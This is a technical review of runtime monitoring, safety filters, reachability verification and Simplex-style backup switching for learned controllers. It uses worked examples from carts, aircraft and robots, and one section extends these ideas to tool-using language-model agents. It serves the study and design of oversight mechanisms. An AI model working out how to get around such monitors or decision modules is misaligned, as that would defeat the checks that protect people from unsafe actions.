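# Runtime monitoring and safety verification of learned controllers, from physical systems to language models

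## What makes a learned controller safe?

Run time assurance means checking a control system while it operates and overruling it when its next action would lead to harm. Control engineers and computer scientists both work on it, so it is also called safety filtering, runtime enforcement and shielding. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote et al., 2021) lists uses in cars, walking robots, aircraft and spacecraft. Much of the current interest comes from *learned controllers*, which are rules for choosing actions that come out of training, such as a neural network that steers a car or a language model that operates software by issuing commands. A learned controller can perform very well and still be far too complex to verify completely. The usual answer is to leave it unchanged and add a simpler mechanism that engineers can verify and that can overrule the controller.

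### The feedback loop

A controller works in a loop with the thing it controls, which engineers call the *plant*. The plant might be a vehicle, a chemical reactor or a computer's file system. The plant's *state*, written x, is the list of quantities needed to predict what it will do next. The controller reads the state and picks an *action* u, the plant responds, and the controller reads the new state. An equation of the form dx/dt = f(x, u) gives the rate at which the state changes, which depends on the current state and the action.

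Suppose a cart is rolling towards a wall. Its state is its distance d from the wall and its speed v towards the wall. The action can be any acceleration u from −a (full braking) to +a (full throttle). The distance shrinks at rate v, and the speed changes at rate u.

If the controller is a simple formula, an engineer can put it into these equations and work out on paper what the loop will do. With a trained network, the plant's equations stay the same, but the rule for choosing u is a function with perhaps millions of fitted parameters that nobody designed part by part. Researchers can prove some properties of some networks before deployment, but Hobbs and colleagues judge that these systems are often too complex for rigorous guarantees. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) adds that a system that is still learning can't be verified upfront,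 even if it happens to be safe, because nobody knows in advance how it will behave.

Testing does not fill the gap. Commercial aviation counts a failure as "extremely improbable" at about one in a billion flight hours, which would take a single aircraft more than 100,000 years to fly. Good test scores also carry over poorly to conditions the tests left out. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements, changing one aspect of the simulated scene at a time. π0 completed 94.2% of its tasks under the original conditions, 79.4% with noisy images, and 6.6% when the arm started from a different pose. OpenVLA-OFT fell from 97.1% to 92.4% when the background changed, and to 37.2% when the starting pose changed. Newer policies have the same problem. The one in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural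 in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) scores 88.1% under sensor noise, the best of the models compared, but 9.8% when the camera moves.

These are failures to finish a task in simulation, so they do not measure danger directly, but they show that high average performance is a poor guide to where a policy will fail. A safety argument that assumes the policy will behave as it did in tests has the same weakness.

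### Undamaged and already doomed

A safe state must meet the safety requirements now and leave the controller a way to keep meeting them. For a cart that must not hit a wall, the requirement is that its distance from the wall, d, never falls below zero. Hobbs and colleagues call the states that meet such requirements at a given instant the *constraint set*. They give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car is in the constraint set because it has not yet hit the wall, but no driver or computer can prevent the crash.

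Under full braking, the cart's speed falls by a every second, so it takes v/a seconds to stop. Its average speed over that time is v/2, so it travels v²/(2a). It can therefore stop in time if and only if d ≥ v²/(2a). With a = 5 m/s², the stopping distance is 10 m at v = 10 m/s and 40 m at v = 20 m/s.

Now define

h = d − v²/(2a),

which is the gap that would remain if the cart braked fully from this moment on. (If the cart is rolling away from the wall, h is simply d.) The *safe set* is the set of all states x with h(x) ≥ 0, and this sign convention holds throughout, although some of the older literature uses the opposite one. A cart at 10 m/s with 8 m to go has h = −2 m. It is undamaged, and it will hit the wall at about 4.5 m/s however hard it brakes.

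Such states exist in most systems with momentum, and in many without. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) use the term *viability kernel* for the states from which at least one controller can avoid failure for all time. A trajectory that leaves the kernel fails within finite time. They point out that forbidding the controller to step into a failure state is not enough, because it may reach a state where every available action leads to failure. A check therefore has to look ahead. The cart's h does this in one line of algebra. For most plants nobody has such a formula, and the check may have to simulate an emergency manoeuvre from the current state instead.

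The look-ahead is only as accurate as the model it uses. If the track is wet and the brakes deliver 4 m/s² instead of the 5 m/s² the engineer assumed, the true stopping distance from 10 m/s is 12.5 m. A cart with 11 m left cannot stop in time, even though its computed margin is +1 m.

### Staying inside the safe set

A set is *forward invariant* if a system that starts in it never leaves it. This property depends on both the plant and the controller. The cart's safe set is forward invariant under a controller that brakes in time, but not under one that holds the throttle open. *On the Degree of Safety* (2026) separates this from *controlled invariance*, which requires only that some admissible controller could keep the state inside the set. The cart's safe set is controlled invariant no matter which network is driving, since full braking is always available. We must still ensure that the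 cart stays inside the set when the network is driving.

Following every possible trajectory is infeasible, but it is enough to check the edge of the set. If h is not decreasing at any state where h = 0, then, under mild smoothness conditions, no trajectory can cross from positive to negative h. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces this result to work by the mathematician Nagumo in the 1940s.

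A condition that applies only at the edge gives the controller no guidance until the system gets there. But requiring that h never decrease anywhere would be much too strict. For a cart moving towards the wall, dh/dt = −v(1 + u/a), which is negative for every action except full braking, so the cart would have to brake fully even when it was a kilometre away.

The modern formulation sits between the two. It is the *barrier condition*:

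dh/dt ≥ −αh

In words: the margin may shrink, but no faster than a fixed multiple α of the margin that is left. A system far from the edge can approach it quickly. Close to the edge it must slow down, and at the edge itself, where h = 0, the permitted rate of decrease is zero. A margin that starts at h(0) can shrink at most like h(0)e^(−αt), which never reaches zero. A function h for which some available action always meets the condition is a *barrier function*. (The general theory replaces αh with any strictly increasing function of h that is zero at zero.)

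For the approaching cart, the condition is u ≤ a(αh/v − 1). With v = 10 m/s, a = 5 m/s² and α = 1 per second, the cart may do anything at 30 m from the wall, including full throttle. At 20 m it may hold its speed but not accelerate. At 15 m it must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more, and at 10 m it must brake fully.

Ames and colleagues give the theorem behind this. The safe set is forward invariant if h is continuously differentiable, its gradient does not vanish on the edge of the safe set, and the controller is Lipschitz continuous (small changes of state produce proportionally small changes of action) and meets the barrier condition at every state. Such a controller also drives the system back if noise or a modelling error pushes it outside. This recovery requires the condition to be achievable outside the safe set as well, which is not true for the cart. Once h is negative, full braking only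 keeps h from decreasing further, and the cart still hits the wall.

### Monitors, filters and backups

The theorem does not guarantee that a trained network will meet the barrier condition, and in general there is no reason to expect it to. Another component in the control loop has to enforce the condition.

A *runtime monitor* observes the running system and raises an alarm, without changing any action. A *safety filter* checks each proposed action and replaces or blocks it if it is unsafe. The replacement may come from a *backup controller*, a simpler or better understood controller that takes over when the filter rejects the learned controller's action. In other designs, the filter computes the smallest correction that satisfies the barrier condition.

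An incident over Arizona in May 2016, which Hobbs and colleagues recount, shows the difference between monitoring and intervening. A student pilot in an F-16 passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. A recorded voice in the cockpit called out the altitude, and the instructor, watching from another aircraft, shouted over the radio to recover. Neither form of monitoring helped, because the only controller that could respond was the unconscious pilot. Then the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The unverified controller here was a human, but the mechanism does not depend on what is flying the aircraft, which is why engineers hope to use it with neural networks.

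Alarms are still useful, but only if they come early enough and somebody or something can act on them. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) asks designers to specify a required response and a deadline for every condition they monitor, because detecting a problem doesn't help once it is too late to intervene safely. An alarm that sounds when the cart's h turns negative is late by definition. Könighofer and colleagues similarly criticise traditional runtime enforcement for intervening only when the recorded behaviour would start to break a rule.

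According to *Physical AI* (2026), a filter must meet the control deadline, use sufficiently fresh state estimates, and have a feasible alternative available. A filter can also prevent accidents but stop the system from completing its task. Jun and Joa (2026), in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, combined four trained parking policies, one for each parking space, into a single controller for a simulated car. In the episodes they illustrate, the unfiltered controller crashes. Their filter plans a collision-free trajectory every 0.1 seconds. Over 100 scenarios, it had no collisions and parked the car in 98 with a one-second look-ahead and 99 with a two-second look-ahead. A simpler filter kept to whichever route the learned controller favoured most. In the 50 scenarios where a wall blocked the initially favoured routes, that filter never parked the car, even with the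 longer look-ahead. In the episode shown, the car stopped near the wall and stayed there.

### Continuous time and sampled time

The barrier condition has to hold at every instant, but a computer can only check it at discrete times. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) describes this scheme, in which the controller reads the state from the sensors, computes an action, and holds that action constant until the next check. The time between two checks is the *sampling interval*.

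Engineers often describe such a system in discrete time, with a rule x_(k+1) = F(x_k, u_k) that gives the next sampled state from the current state and control input. This rule matches how the computer works, but it leaves out what the plant does between samples.

Between two checks, the cart can lose the ability to stop in time. Let v = 10 m/s, a = 5 m/s² and d = 12 m, so that h = 2 m, and choose a permissive α of 10 per second. The barrier condition then allows full throttle. With continuous checking, the allowed throttle would decrease as h shrinks. But if the computer checks only every 0.1 seconds, the cart accelerates for the whole interval. At the next check it is 10.975 m from the wall at 10.5 m/s and needs 11.025 m to stop, so it will crash even though it passed every earlier check. *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2021) makes the general point that meeting the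 continuous-time condition only at the sampled moments is not sufficient for safety. Sampled-data control theory provides the extra margin needed to cover the time between checks.

### A language model in the same loop

A language model runs in discrete steps. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next *token*, a word or part of a word, and the software draws one. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) formalises this as a discrete stochastic dynamical system whose state is the entire token sequence so far, so the state grows at every step, whereas the cart's always consists of two numbers. Some token sequences form *tool calls*, such as instructions to delete a file or pay an invoice, which the surrounding software executes. The result returns to the model as more text, completing a feedback loop. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates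 for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) accordingly treats the model as an opaque feedback controller and the software around it as the plant. The controller is unusual because identical prompts can yield different outputs, as *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) notes. The idea of a safe set still applies if the set is defined by consequences. In *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025), a shopping agent fails when the user's bank balance drops below the monthly cost of living, whatever the text looked like, and there are again states from which no sequence of actions avoids failure. The derivative dh/dt and the safe fallback are harder to carry over. Text has no natural counterpart to dh/dt, because a single tool call can take the system from a comfortable margin to an irreversible loss. The cart can always brake, while the usual fallback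 for a language model is to refuse, which Pandya and colleagues show can itself be dangerous, as when a model causes an accident by refusing to steer a fast car away from an obstacle.

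## What can be proved before deployment?

Engineers would need no monitor or filter if they could prove in advance that the learned controller keeps the system safe. They sometimes can for small networks and well-understood plants. One method is to use reachability analysis to compute every state the system could reach within a limited time. The other is to look for a certificate, a function such as the cart's h whose properties imply safety, and check that those properties hold at every state.

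### Following a whole set of states

A simulation tests one starting state, so even a million simulations leave some states untested. *Reachability analysis* avoids this by simulating whole sets of states. The engineer encloses all possible starting states in a set, often a box that gives a lower and an upper limit for each state variable. A tool then calculates limits on the network's output across the box, combines them with the plant's equations, and gets a new box that contains every possible next state. It repeats the step with the new box. If no box touches an unsafe state, the system is safe over the period the calculation covers.

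A box that is too small would make the proof wrong, so the tools always round outwards. Engineers call the excess *over-approximation*, and it builds up from step to step. Take a plant with one state variable and the rule x_(k+1) = x_k + u_k. The controller is a network with two neurons:

u = 0.5·ReLU(−x) − 0.5·ReLU(x)

ReLU(z), a common building block of neural networks, equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Whatever the sign of x, the formula gives u = −0.5x, so each step halves x. If x starts between −1 and 1, it lies between −0.5 and 0.5 after one step.

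A tool that treats every quantity as a separate interval computes a much wider range. Both ReLU terms lie between 0 and 1, so u lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and adding the interval for x gives −1.5 to 1.5. This range allows for the combination x = 1 and u = 0.5, which the controller never produces. The next step widens the interval by half again, to −2.25 to 2.25. If states beyond ±2 are unsafe, the proof fails at this second step, although the real system moves toward zero.

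Better tools track how u depends on x. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that encloses each ReLU between two straight lines instead of two constants. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) lies between 0.5x and 0.5x + 0.5. Applying such bounds to the example puts the next state between 0.5x − 0.25 and 0.5x + 0.25, and therefore between −0.75 and 0.75.

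| Steps | True range of x | Straight-line bounds | Separate intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.50 | ±0.75 | ±1.50 |
| 2 | ±0.25 | ±0.56 | ±2.25 |
| 3 | ±0.13 | ±0.42 | ±3.38 |
| 5 | ±0.03 | ±0.24 | ±7.59 |

The tool can tighten the result by splitting the box. When x lies between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) is x and ReLU(−x) is zero, so the straight lines are exact. They are also exact on the negative half. *Branch and bound* automates this. It splits any box it cannot decide, computes bounds for each part, drops the parts that pass, and keeps splitting the rest. According to Li and colleagues, a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once.

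The number of boxes still grows very fast with the number of state variables. Dividing each variable into 128 parts gives 16,384 boxes for two variables and about 2 × 10²⁵ for twelve. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) tries to ease this "curse of dimensionality" by combining the forward calculation with a backward one that finds which states can lead to a target set.

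Boxes also lose precision when the plant rotates its states. The smallest upright box that holds a square turned by 45 degrees is √2 times as wide as the square. If a new box is drawn around the old one after each turn, then after eight turns the true set is back where it began, but the box is 16 times too wide. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, say this is probably why their box-based tool, CLIPPER, does worse on turning vehicles than CORA, which uses more flexible shapes.

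### Results in 2026

The yearly ARCH-COMP competition runs such tools on shared problems. In the latest round, four tools attempted 12 benchmarks on the same hardware (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*). Three model a controller that updates at fixed intervals and a plant that moves continuously in between. The table gives the time each of these three took to find a proof.

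| Benchmark | State variables | Horizon | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control behind a braking car | 6 | 5 s, 50 updates | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Unicycle steering to a target | 4 | 10 s, 50 updates | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | 7.1 s |
| Double pendulum (less robust controller) | 4 | 1 s, 20 updates | no proof | 67.3 s | 824.7 s |
| Quadrotor reaching a set height | 12 | 5 s, 50 updates | 33.4 s | 3,465.8 s | no proof |
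| Robot avoiding an obstacle (standard controller) | 4 | 6 s, 30 updates | 411.6 s | 134.9 s | no proof |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s, 40 updates | no proof | no result | no proof |

The number of state variables is only part of the difficulty. The docking problem has four, and its plant is linear, but its speed limit depends on the distance to the other spacecraft, and no tool has proved that the controller obeys this limit over the full range of starting speeds. JuliaReach proved it only after halving that range. In the cart-pole benchmark, where a cart balances a pole, the controller updates every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in ten seconds. CORA found a proof only for a starting set shrunk to 40% of its original width in each dimension.

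A tool may fail to prove that a safe controller is safe because its over-approximation is too loose. To prove that a controller is unsafe, the tool needs an actual trajectory that breaks the rule. Three tools found such a trajectory for the benchmark's airplane controller, and the one JuliaReach found breaks the rule within seven control updates.

Even the successful proofs are narrow. The quadrotor proof covers five seconds of flight from one box of starting states, and the cruise control proof covers one particular braking command by the car in front. Sasaki and colleagues report that the returning tools proved essentially the same instances as in 2025, although JuliaReach became much faster, cutting its time on the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

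Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on discrete-time versions of 12 instances from the 2025 round, drawn from nine of the competition's systems. They left out the double pendulum, the cart-pole and an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark. CLIPPER carries its straight-line bounds across many time steps when a step-by-step calculation is too loose. It certified six of the eight instances that meet their specification, but not the quadrotor or the spacecraft docking. It took 0.5 seconds on cruise control, compared with 12 and 111 seconds for two older tools of the same family. These proofs do not cover what happens between samples.

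### Frequent updates are harder to verify

A controller usually performs better when it updates more often, because it acts on fresher data, but verification gets harder because every update adds some over-approximation. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, measured this effect on a network that steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images. The state consists of the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error. They divided the possible states into 16,384 cells and identified the cells from which they could prove the aircraft would stay on the runway. These made up 90% of the cells at one update per second, 76% at ten and 0% at a hundred.

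They then treated the controller as if it updated continuously. In each cell they replaced the network with a linear formula plus an error margin, which lets ordinary reachability tools analyse the whole loop in continuous time. This verified 84% of the cells, provided that the error margins are large enough. They tried to confirm the margins with two network verifiers but got no answer for about 80% of the cells, even though one verifier had up to 12 hours per query. A few margins were about 5% too small. With every margin widened by 10%, 83% of the cells were still verified, but most of the margins remain unconfirmed, so the proof is not yet complete. They leave the slightly irregular update intervals of real controllers to future work.

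### Training a controller that is easier to verify

The obstacle-avoidance benchmark includes a second network of the same size, trained on whole sets of states instead of single points to make it more robust. CORA verified this network in 2.3 seconds, compared with 411.6 for the standard one, and CROWN-Reach took 22.5 seconds, compared with 134.9. JuliaReach, which had failed on the standard network, took 7.6 seconds. So the difficulty of a proof depends a good deal on how the network was trained, even when the task and the plant stay the same.

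Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025), in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, put the reachability calculation inside the training loop. In every round, a fast verifier computes the boxes for the current network. Training then adjusts the network to move the boxes towards the goal and away from obstacles, and to keep them small. In one test, they trained two unicycle controllers, one with a strong penalty on box size and one with a weak penalty. The two behaved almost identically, but the fast verifier's boxes were much tighter for the controller trained with the strong penalty. The method also worked for a quadrotor model with six state variables over 20 steps. Because the penalties only encourage safety, the finished controller still has to pass a separate verification.

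One of their experiments also extended the guarantee beyond a fixed number of steps. They penalized boxes that keep changing late in the run, and the box for step 23 ended up inside the box for step 22. Every state in the step-22 box therefore leads to another state in that box, which makes the box forward invariant. The 23-step calculation thus gives a guarantee for all later time.

### Checking a certificate

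A barrier function gives the same kind of unlimited guarantee without following any trajectory. The barrier condition, dh/dt ≥ −αh, depends only on the current state and action, so the proof requires only checking that the network's action satisfies it at every state in the safe set.

The verifier that Li and colleagues describe can do this because it accepts any formula built from standard operations, including one that contains both the network and the plant's equations. It works on boxes, but safe sets usually have curved edges. Li and colleagues therefore draw a box around the safe set and use the verifier to check that, at every point in the box, either the barrier condition holds or h is negative. The verifier first searches for a counterexample. If it finds none, it computes bounds for the whole box, then splits the box until every part passes or time runs out.

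For most plants nobody knows a suitable h, so researchers often train a second network to serve as h. They train it on sampled states, use the verifier to search for a state where the condition fails, add that state to the training data, and repeat. Chaudhury and colleagues note that it is not obvious which states to add, or how many. A poor choice slows the process but doesn't weaken the proof, which depends only on the final check.

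### Certificates for random systems

Sensor noise, gusts of wind and random faults make the next state uncertain, and absolute safety is then often out of reach. A *stochastic barrier certificate* bounds the probability of harm instead. It is a function B of the state that meets these conditions:

- B(x) ≥ 0 at every state.
- B(x) ≥ 1 at every unsafe state.
- From every safe state, the expected value of B after the next step is no higher than B is now.

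Unlike h, B is high where there is danger. If such a function exists, a system that starts at x₀ stays safe forever with probability at least 1 − B(x₀).

To see why, follow the system until it first becomes unsafe, and freeze it there. Before that moment the expected value of B never rises, and afterwards B stays constant. So after any number N of steps, the expected value of B is still at most B(x₀). Let p be the probability that the system has become unsafe by step N. In those cases B is at least 1, and in all other cases it is at least 0, so its expected value is at least p. Together:

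p ≤ E[B(x_N)] ≤ B(x₀)

This holds for every N, so the probability of ever becoming unsafe is also at most B(x₀). A *supermartingale* is a quantity whose expected next value never exceeds its current value.

Suppose the one-variable system from earlier has a faulty motor. In each step, x halves with probability 0.9 and doubles with probability 0.1. States with |x| ≥ 2 are unsafe, and x starts at 1. The function B = x²/4 equals 1 at the edge of the unsafe region, and each step multiplies it on average by 0.9 × 1/4 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.625, so it is a valid certificate. Since B(1) = 0.25, the system stays safe with probability at least 75%. The function B = |x|³/8 is also valid and raises the bound to 87.5%. The exact probability is 8/9, or about 88.9%. The function B = x⁴/16 would give a bound of 93.75%, which is too high, but it fails the third condition because each step multiplies it on average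 by about 1.66.

If the noise does not fade as the system settles, B may have to rise a little on average. If the average rise is at most c per step, the same argument shows that the system stays safe for N steps with probability at least 1 − B(x₀) − cN. This bound falls as N grows, so it is useful only for a limited time.

Checking the conditions at every state is again the hard part. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) calls this an open challenge for neural network certificates. Existing methods for discrete-time random systems are mostly limited to few dimensions because they divide the state space, and sometimes the possible noise values, into small cells.

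### What an offline proof leaves uncovered

All these proofs are about a model of the system, and the model may be wrong. If the faulty motor doubles x one time in four instead of one time in ten, the true probability of staying safe drops to two thirds, but the certified probability is still 87.5%. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) is about auditing such a certificate during operation. Engineers can also build a margin for disturbances into the proof, but they must then assume how large the disturbances can get.

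The verification result can depend even on the controller's timing. In the competition's single pendulum benchmark, three tools proved that the controller meets its specification when it updates every 0.05 seconds. The fourth tool, immrax, assumes continuous updates, under which the pendulum fails to reach the required range in time. Akinwande and colleagues, who approximated the plant in discrete time, also found that the specification does not hold.

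Conditions can also change after the proof. In *Case Study*, Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) trained a network to steer a small simulated robot in a space without obstacles, then added obstacles. No earlier proof could have covered them because their positions were unknown, so the researchers ran the reachability calculation every 0.2 seconds during the drive and switched to an obstacle-avoidance controller whenever the computed reachable set touched an obstacle. Looking further ahead took more computing time and made the sets looser. The avoidance controller was in use 27% of the time with a look-ahead of 10 steps and 32% with 30 steps.

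Network size also limits what can be proved. The competition's networks have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, whereas large language models have billions of parameters. Sasaki and colleagues note that verifying a neural network is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case.

When a controller takes images as input, verification also requires specifying which images are possible, and there is no established mathematical description of everything a camera might see. For the taxiing aircraft, ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues followed earlier work and replaced the camera with a second network. It generates a greyscale image of 8 by 16 pixels from the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that represent variations in the surroundings. The guarantee covers only the images this network can generate, and a real runway may look different.

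Text has no comparable substitute. No equation describes what text a user or a web page will supply next, and boxes help little because tokens with neighbouring numbers can have unrelated meanings. Listing the possibilities is also infeasible, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a conversation can continue in about 10⁴⁷ ways over the next ten tokens.

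## How does switching to a backup controller work?

The *Simplex architecture* is the standard design for pairing an unproven controller with a backup. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace it in *ASTM F3269* to a 1998 paper by Seto and others on upgrading control software during operation, and to a 2001 paper in which Lui Sha described the idea as using simplicity to control complexity.

The architecture has three parts. The *advanced controller*, here the learned controller, performs well but is unverified. The *backup controller*, often called the baseline controller, may be slow or clumsy, but engineers have proved that it keeps the plant safe starting from any state in a known set. The *decision module* chooses which controller acts in each control period.

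### The switching condition

The *recoverable region*, R, is the set of states from which the backup controller can keep the plant safe forever. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) defines it as the largest set that contains no unsafe state and is forward invariant under the backup controller, meaning that a plant that starts in the set stays in it. For a cart whose backup controller brakes fully, R is the safe set h ≥ 0, where h is the gap that would remain after an emergency stop.

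The decision module allows the learned controller's action u only if the state after one period of u would still lie in R. Otherwise the backup acts. Checking only that the current state is in R isn't enough, because u runs for a whole period before the next check and could take the state out of R, where the backup can no longer guarantee safety.

This rule keeps the system in R forever. If the state is in R now and u passes the check, the module has verified that the next state is also in R. If u fails, the backup acts and keeps the state in R. The same argument applies in every later period. It holds for any learned controller, even a badly trained or malicious one, but it requires that the plant model is correct, that the system starts in R, and that the plant stays safe between the start and end of each period.

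For the cart, let T be the control period. After one period of acceleration u, the speed is v + uT and the distance to the wall is d − vT − uT²/2. The backup can still stop the cart if

d − vT − uT²/2 ≥ (v + uT)²/(2a).

Under full throttle, u = a, this simplifies to h ≥ 2vT + aT². With v = 10 m/s, a = 5 m/s² and T = 0.1 s, the cart needs a margin of 2.05 m, so it must be at least 12.05 m from the wall. The cart in the earlier example, which started 12 m away and lost the ability to stop between two checks, fails this test by 5 cm. If the network instead commands a constant speed, 11 m is enough.

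Phan and colleagues list three ways to carry out the check. If the plant is deterministic, the module can simulate one period. If disturbances matter, it can compute the set of states the plant might reach and test whether all of them are in R. It can also check only the current state against a version of R shrunk beforehand by the furthest the state could move in one period. This last method is quick but cautious, so the cart's backup would take over at 12.05 m even when the network's command would only hold the cart's speed.

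### Checking a plan instead of a controller

All of this assumes that somebody has proved the backup safe throughout R. Engineers can compute a suitable backup when the plant and the safety limits are linear, but they have no direct method for nonlinear ones, as Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) note in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*. Their Black-Box Simplex architecture doesn't need this proof. The decision module checks each plan the backup makes, so the backup can make mistakes and can even be another neural network.

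In each control period:

1. The learned controller proposes an action.
2. The backup controller writes a plan, a finite list of actions that begins with the learned controller's proposal.
3. The decision module simulates the plan, or computes the reachable states if there are disturbances. If the plan is safe, it replaces the stored plan. If the plan is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the old plan stays.
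4. The module sends the first action of the stored plan to the plant and removes it from the list. If only one action is left, the module repeats it.

"Safe" here means *permanently safe*: the plant stays safe while it carries out the listed actions in order and then repeats the last one forever, under every disturbance the model allows. For the cart, a plan could be to apply the network's action for one period, brake to a stop, and then keep acceleration at zero.

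Suppose the cart is 13 m from the wall at 10 m/s and the network proposes full throttle. The plan "full throttle for 0.1 seconds, then brake" needs 12.05 m, so the module accepts it. After 0.1 seconds, the cart is 11.975 m from the wall at 10.5 m/s, and the network proposes full throttle again. The new plan would need 13.175 m, so the module rejects it and takes the next action from the old plan, which is to brake. Stopping takes 11.025 m, so the cart stops 0.95 m from the wall.

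Mehmood and colleagues prove by induction that the stored plan is permanently safe from the current state at the start of every period. This is true at the beginning because the engineers supply a safe first plan. If it is true now, the module either keeps that plan or replaces it with one that has passed the check from the same state, so the chosen plan is permanently safe either way. The plant then carries out the plan's first action. The rest of the plan must be permanently safe from the state the plant reaches, since otherwise the whole plan would not have been, so the claim also holds in the next period. The proof depends only on a correct check, a correct model and a safe first plan, not on any property of either controller.

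A module that rejected every new plan would also be safe, but it would be useless. A second theorem therefore gives conditions under which the module never overrides the learned controller. Each of the learned controller's actions must leave some permanently safe plan available, the backup must find such a plan whenever one exists, and the module must accept it. If any of these conditions fails, the module may override the learned controller more often than necessary, but the system stays safe.

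The first case study is a simulated group of robots that start on a circle and cross to the opposite side. Mehmood and colleagues created unsafe versions of both controllers by cutting their optimisation short. With seven robots, the backup produced paths that would collide at step 11, and the plan stored one step earlier brought the robots to safety. With twelve robots, the module used its stored plan ten times, and every robot reached its target. The smallest distance between any two was 1.724 units, and the required minimum was 1.7. Computing the reachable states for seven robots took about 2 milliseconds of the 0.3-second control period. The proof covers only the sampled moments, so two robots passing at top speed could be 1.7 units apart at consecutive samples but 1.59 units apart in between.

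In the second case study, simulated F-16s fly towards each other across a circle. The backup is a set of neural networks that compress the lookup table of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Most analysis of ACAS Xu covers only two aircraft. With three aircraft, two passed 175 feet apart under the networks alone. Black-Box Simplex, with a required separation of 1,500 feet, kept them at least 1,602 feet apart. With fifteen aircraft, the networks alone caused a collision. Under Black-Box Simplex, the aircraft settled into a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed and stayed at least 1,500.5 feet apart.

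That half-foot margin depends on the simulation being exact and on every aircraft following the shared plan. Computing time is another limit. The simulator runs about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft. If it handled fifteen aircraft one after another, it could simulate only about seven seconds ahead in each two-second control period. If the simulation finishes late, the module stays safe by falling back on its stored plan, but it then overrides the learned controller unnecessarily.

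### Returning control and retraining

In the original Simplex design, the learned controller stays switched off after a failure until somebody re-enables it. Phan and colleagues' *Neural Simplex* retrains the learned controller while it is switched off and returns control to it automatically.

The condition for returning control to the learned controller is stricter than the switching condition. Returning control as soon as the switching condition allows would also be safe, because the module keeps checking, but the two controllers might then alternate every few steps. In one case study, a simulated rover drives to a target among obstacles at up to 0.8 m/s. At full speed, the backup takes over if the next step would bring an obstacle within 0.41 m, and the learned controller gets control back only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away. After stopping the rover, the backup picks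 a safe direction and drives off, since otherwise the rover might never get far enough away to resume its task.

While the backup controller is driving the rover, the learned controller runs in *shadow mode*. It keeps proposing actions, but the rover doesn't carry them out. The software simulates one step of each proposal and gives a large penalty to any that would have triggered a switch. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the network.

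The penalties help a controller learn to avoid unrecoverable actions. In a separate test with an inverted pendulum, Phan and colleagues trained some controllers by replacing each unrecoverable action with the backup's safe one and having the controller learn from the replacement. These controllers proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs, while controllers that were instead penalized for proposing unrecoverable actions never proposed one.

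For the rover, the backup took over during 456 of 10,000 runs, which produced about 71,000 retraining updates. The table shows how the learned controller performed after this retraining, without the backup, from 1,000 starting positions.

| Outcome | Before retraining | 20,000 updates | 50,000 updates | 71,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the target | 865 | 872 | 907 | 970 |
| Would have needed the backup | 100 | 79 | 43 | 8 |
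| Ran out of time | 35 | 49 | 50 | 22 |

Three million more samples of ordinary training helped less than these 71,000 updates, probably because the updates came from situations the controller was getting wrong. The obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, so the table doesn't measure how well the improvement would carry over to a new course.

The other main case study is an artificial pancreas, a pump that gives insulin to people with diabetes. It can't remove insulin once it has been given, so the backup can only switch the pump off. Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained the network, and it reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 simulated test runs. After retraining it did so in none, though the improvement is large partly because the original controller was so poor. In both studies the safety guarantee comes from the decision module, since nobody has proved anything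 about the retrained networks.

### Ground collision avoidance

Fighter aircraft already use this design to protect human pilots. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which rescued the unconscious student over Arizona, treats the pilot as the unverified controller and an autopilot as the backup. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2025) explains how the system decides when to act. The software repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery manoeuvre began now, and compares it with a stored terrain map plus a safety buffer. If the path touches the buffer, the autopilot takes over.

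The F-16's ground collision avoidance system has one recovery manoeuvre, a wings-level climb. A NASA version for small aircraft can also climb while turning left or right, so it can leave the pilot in control until the last workable escape is about to become impossible. *Multi-Trajectory Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Flight Tests (Project Have ESCAPE)* describes a similar method for heavy aircraft, with three or five escape paths and a safety margin measured in time.

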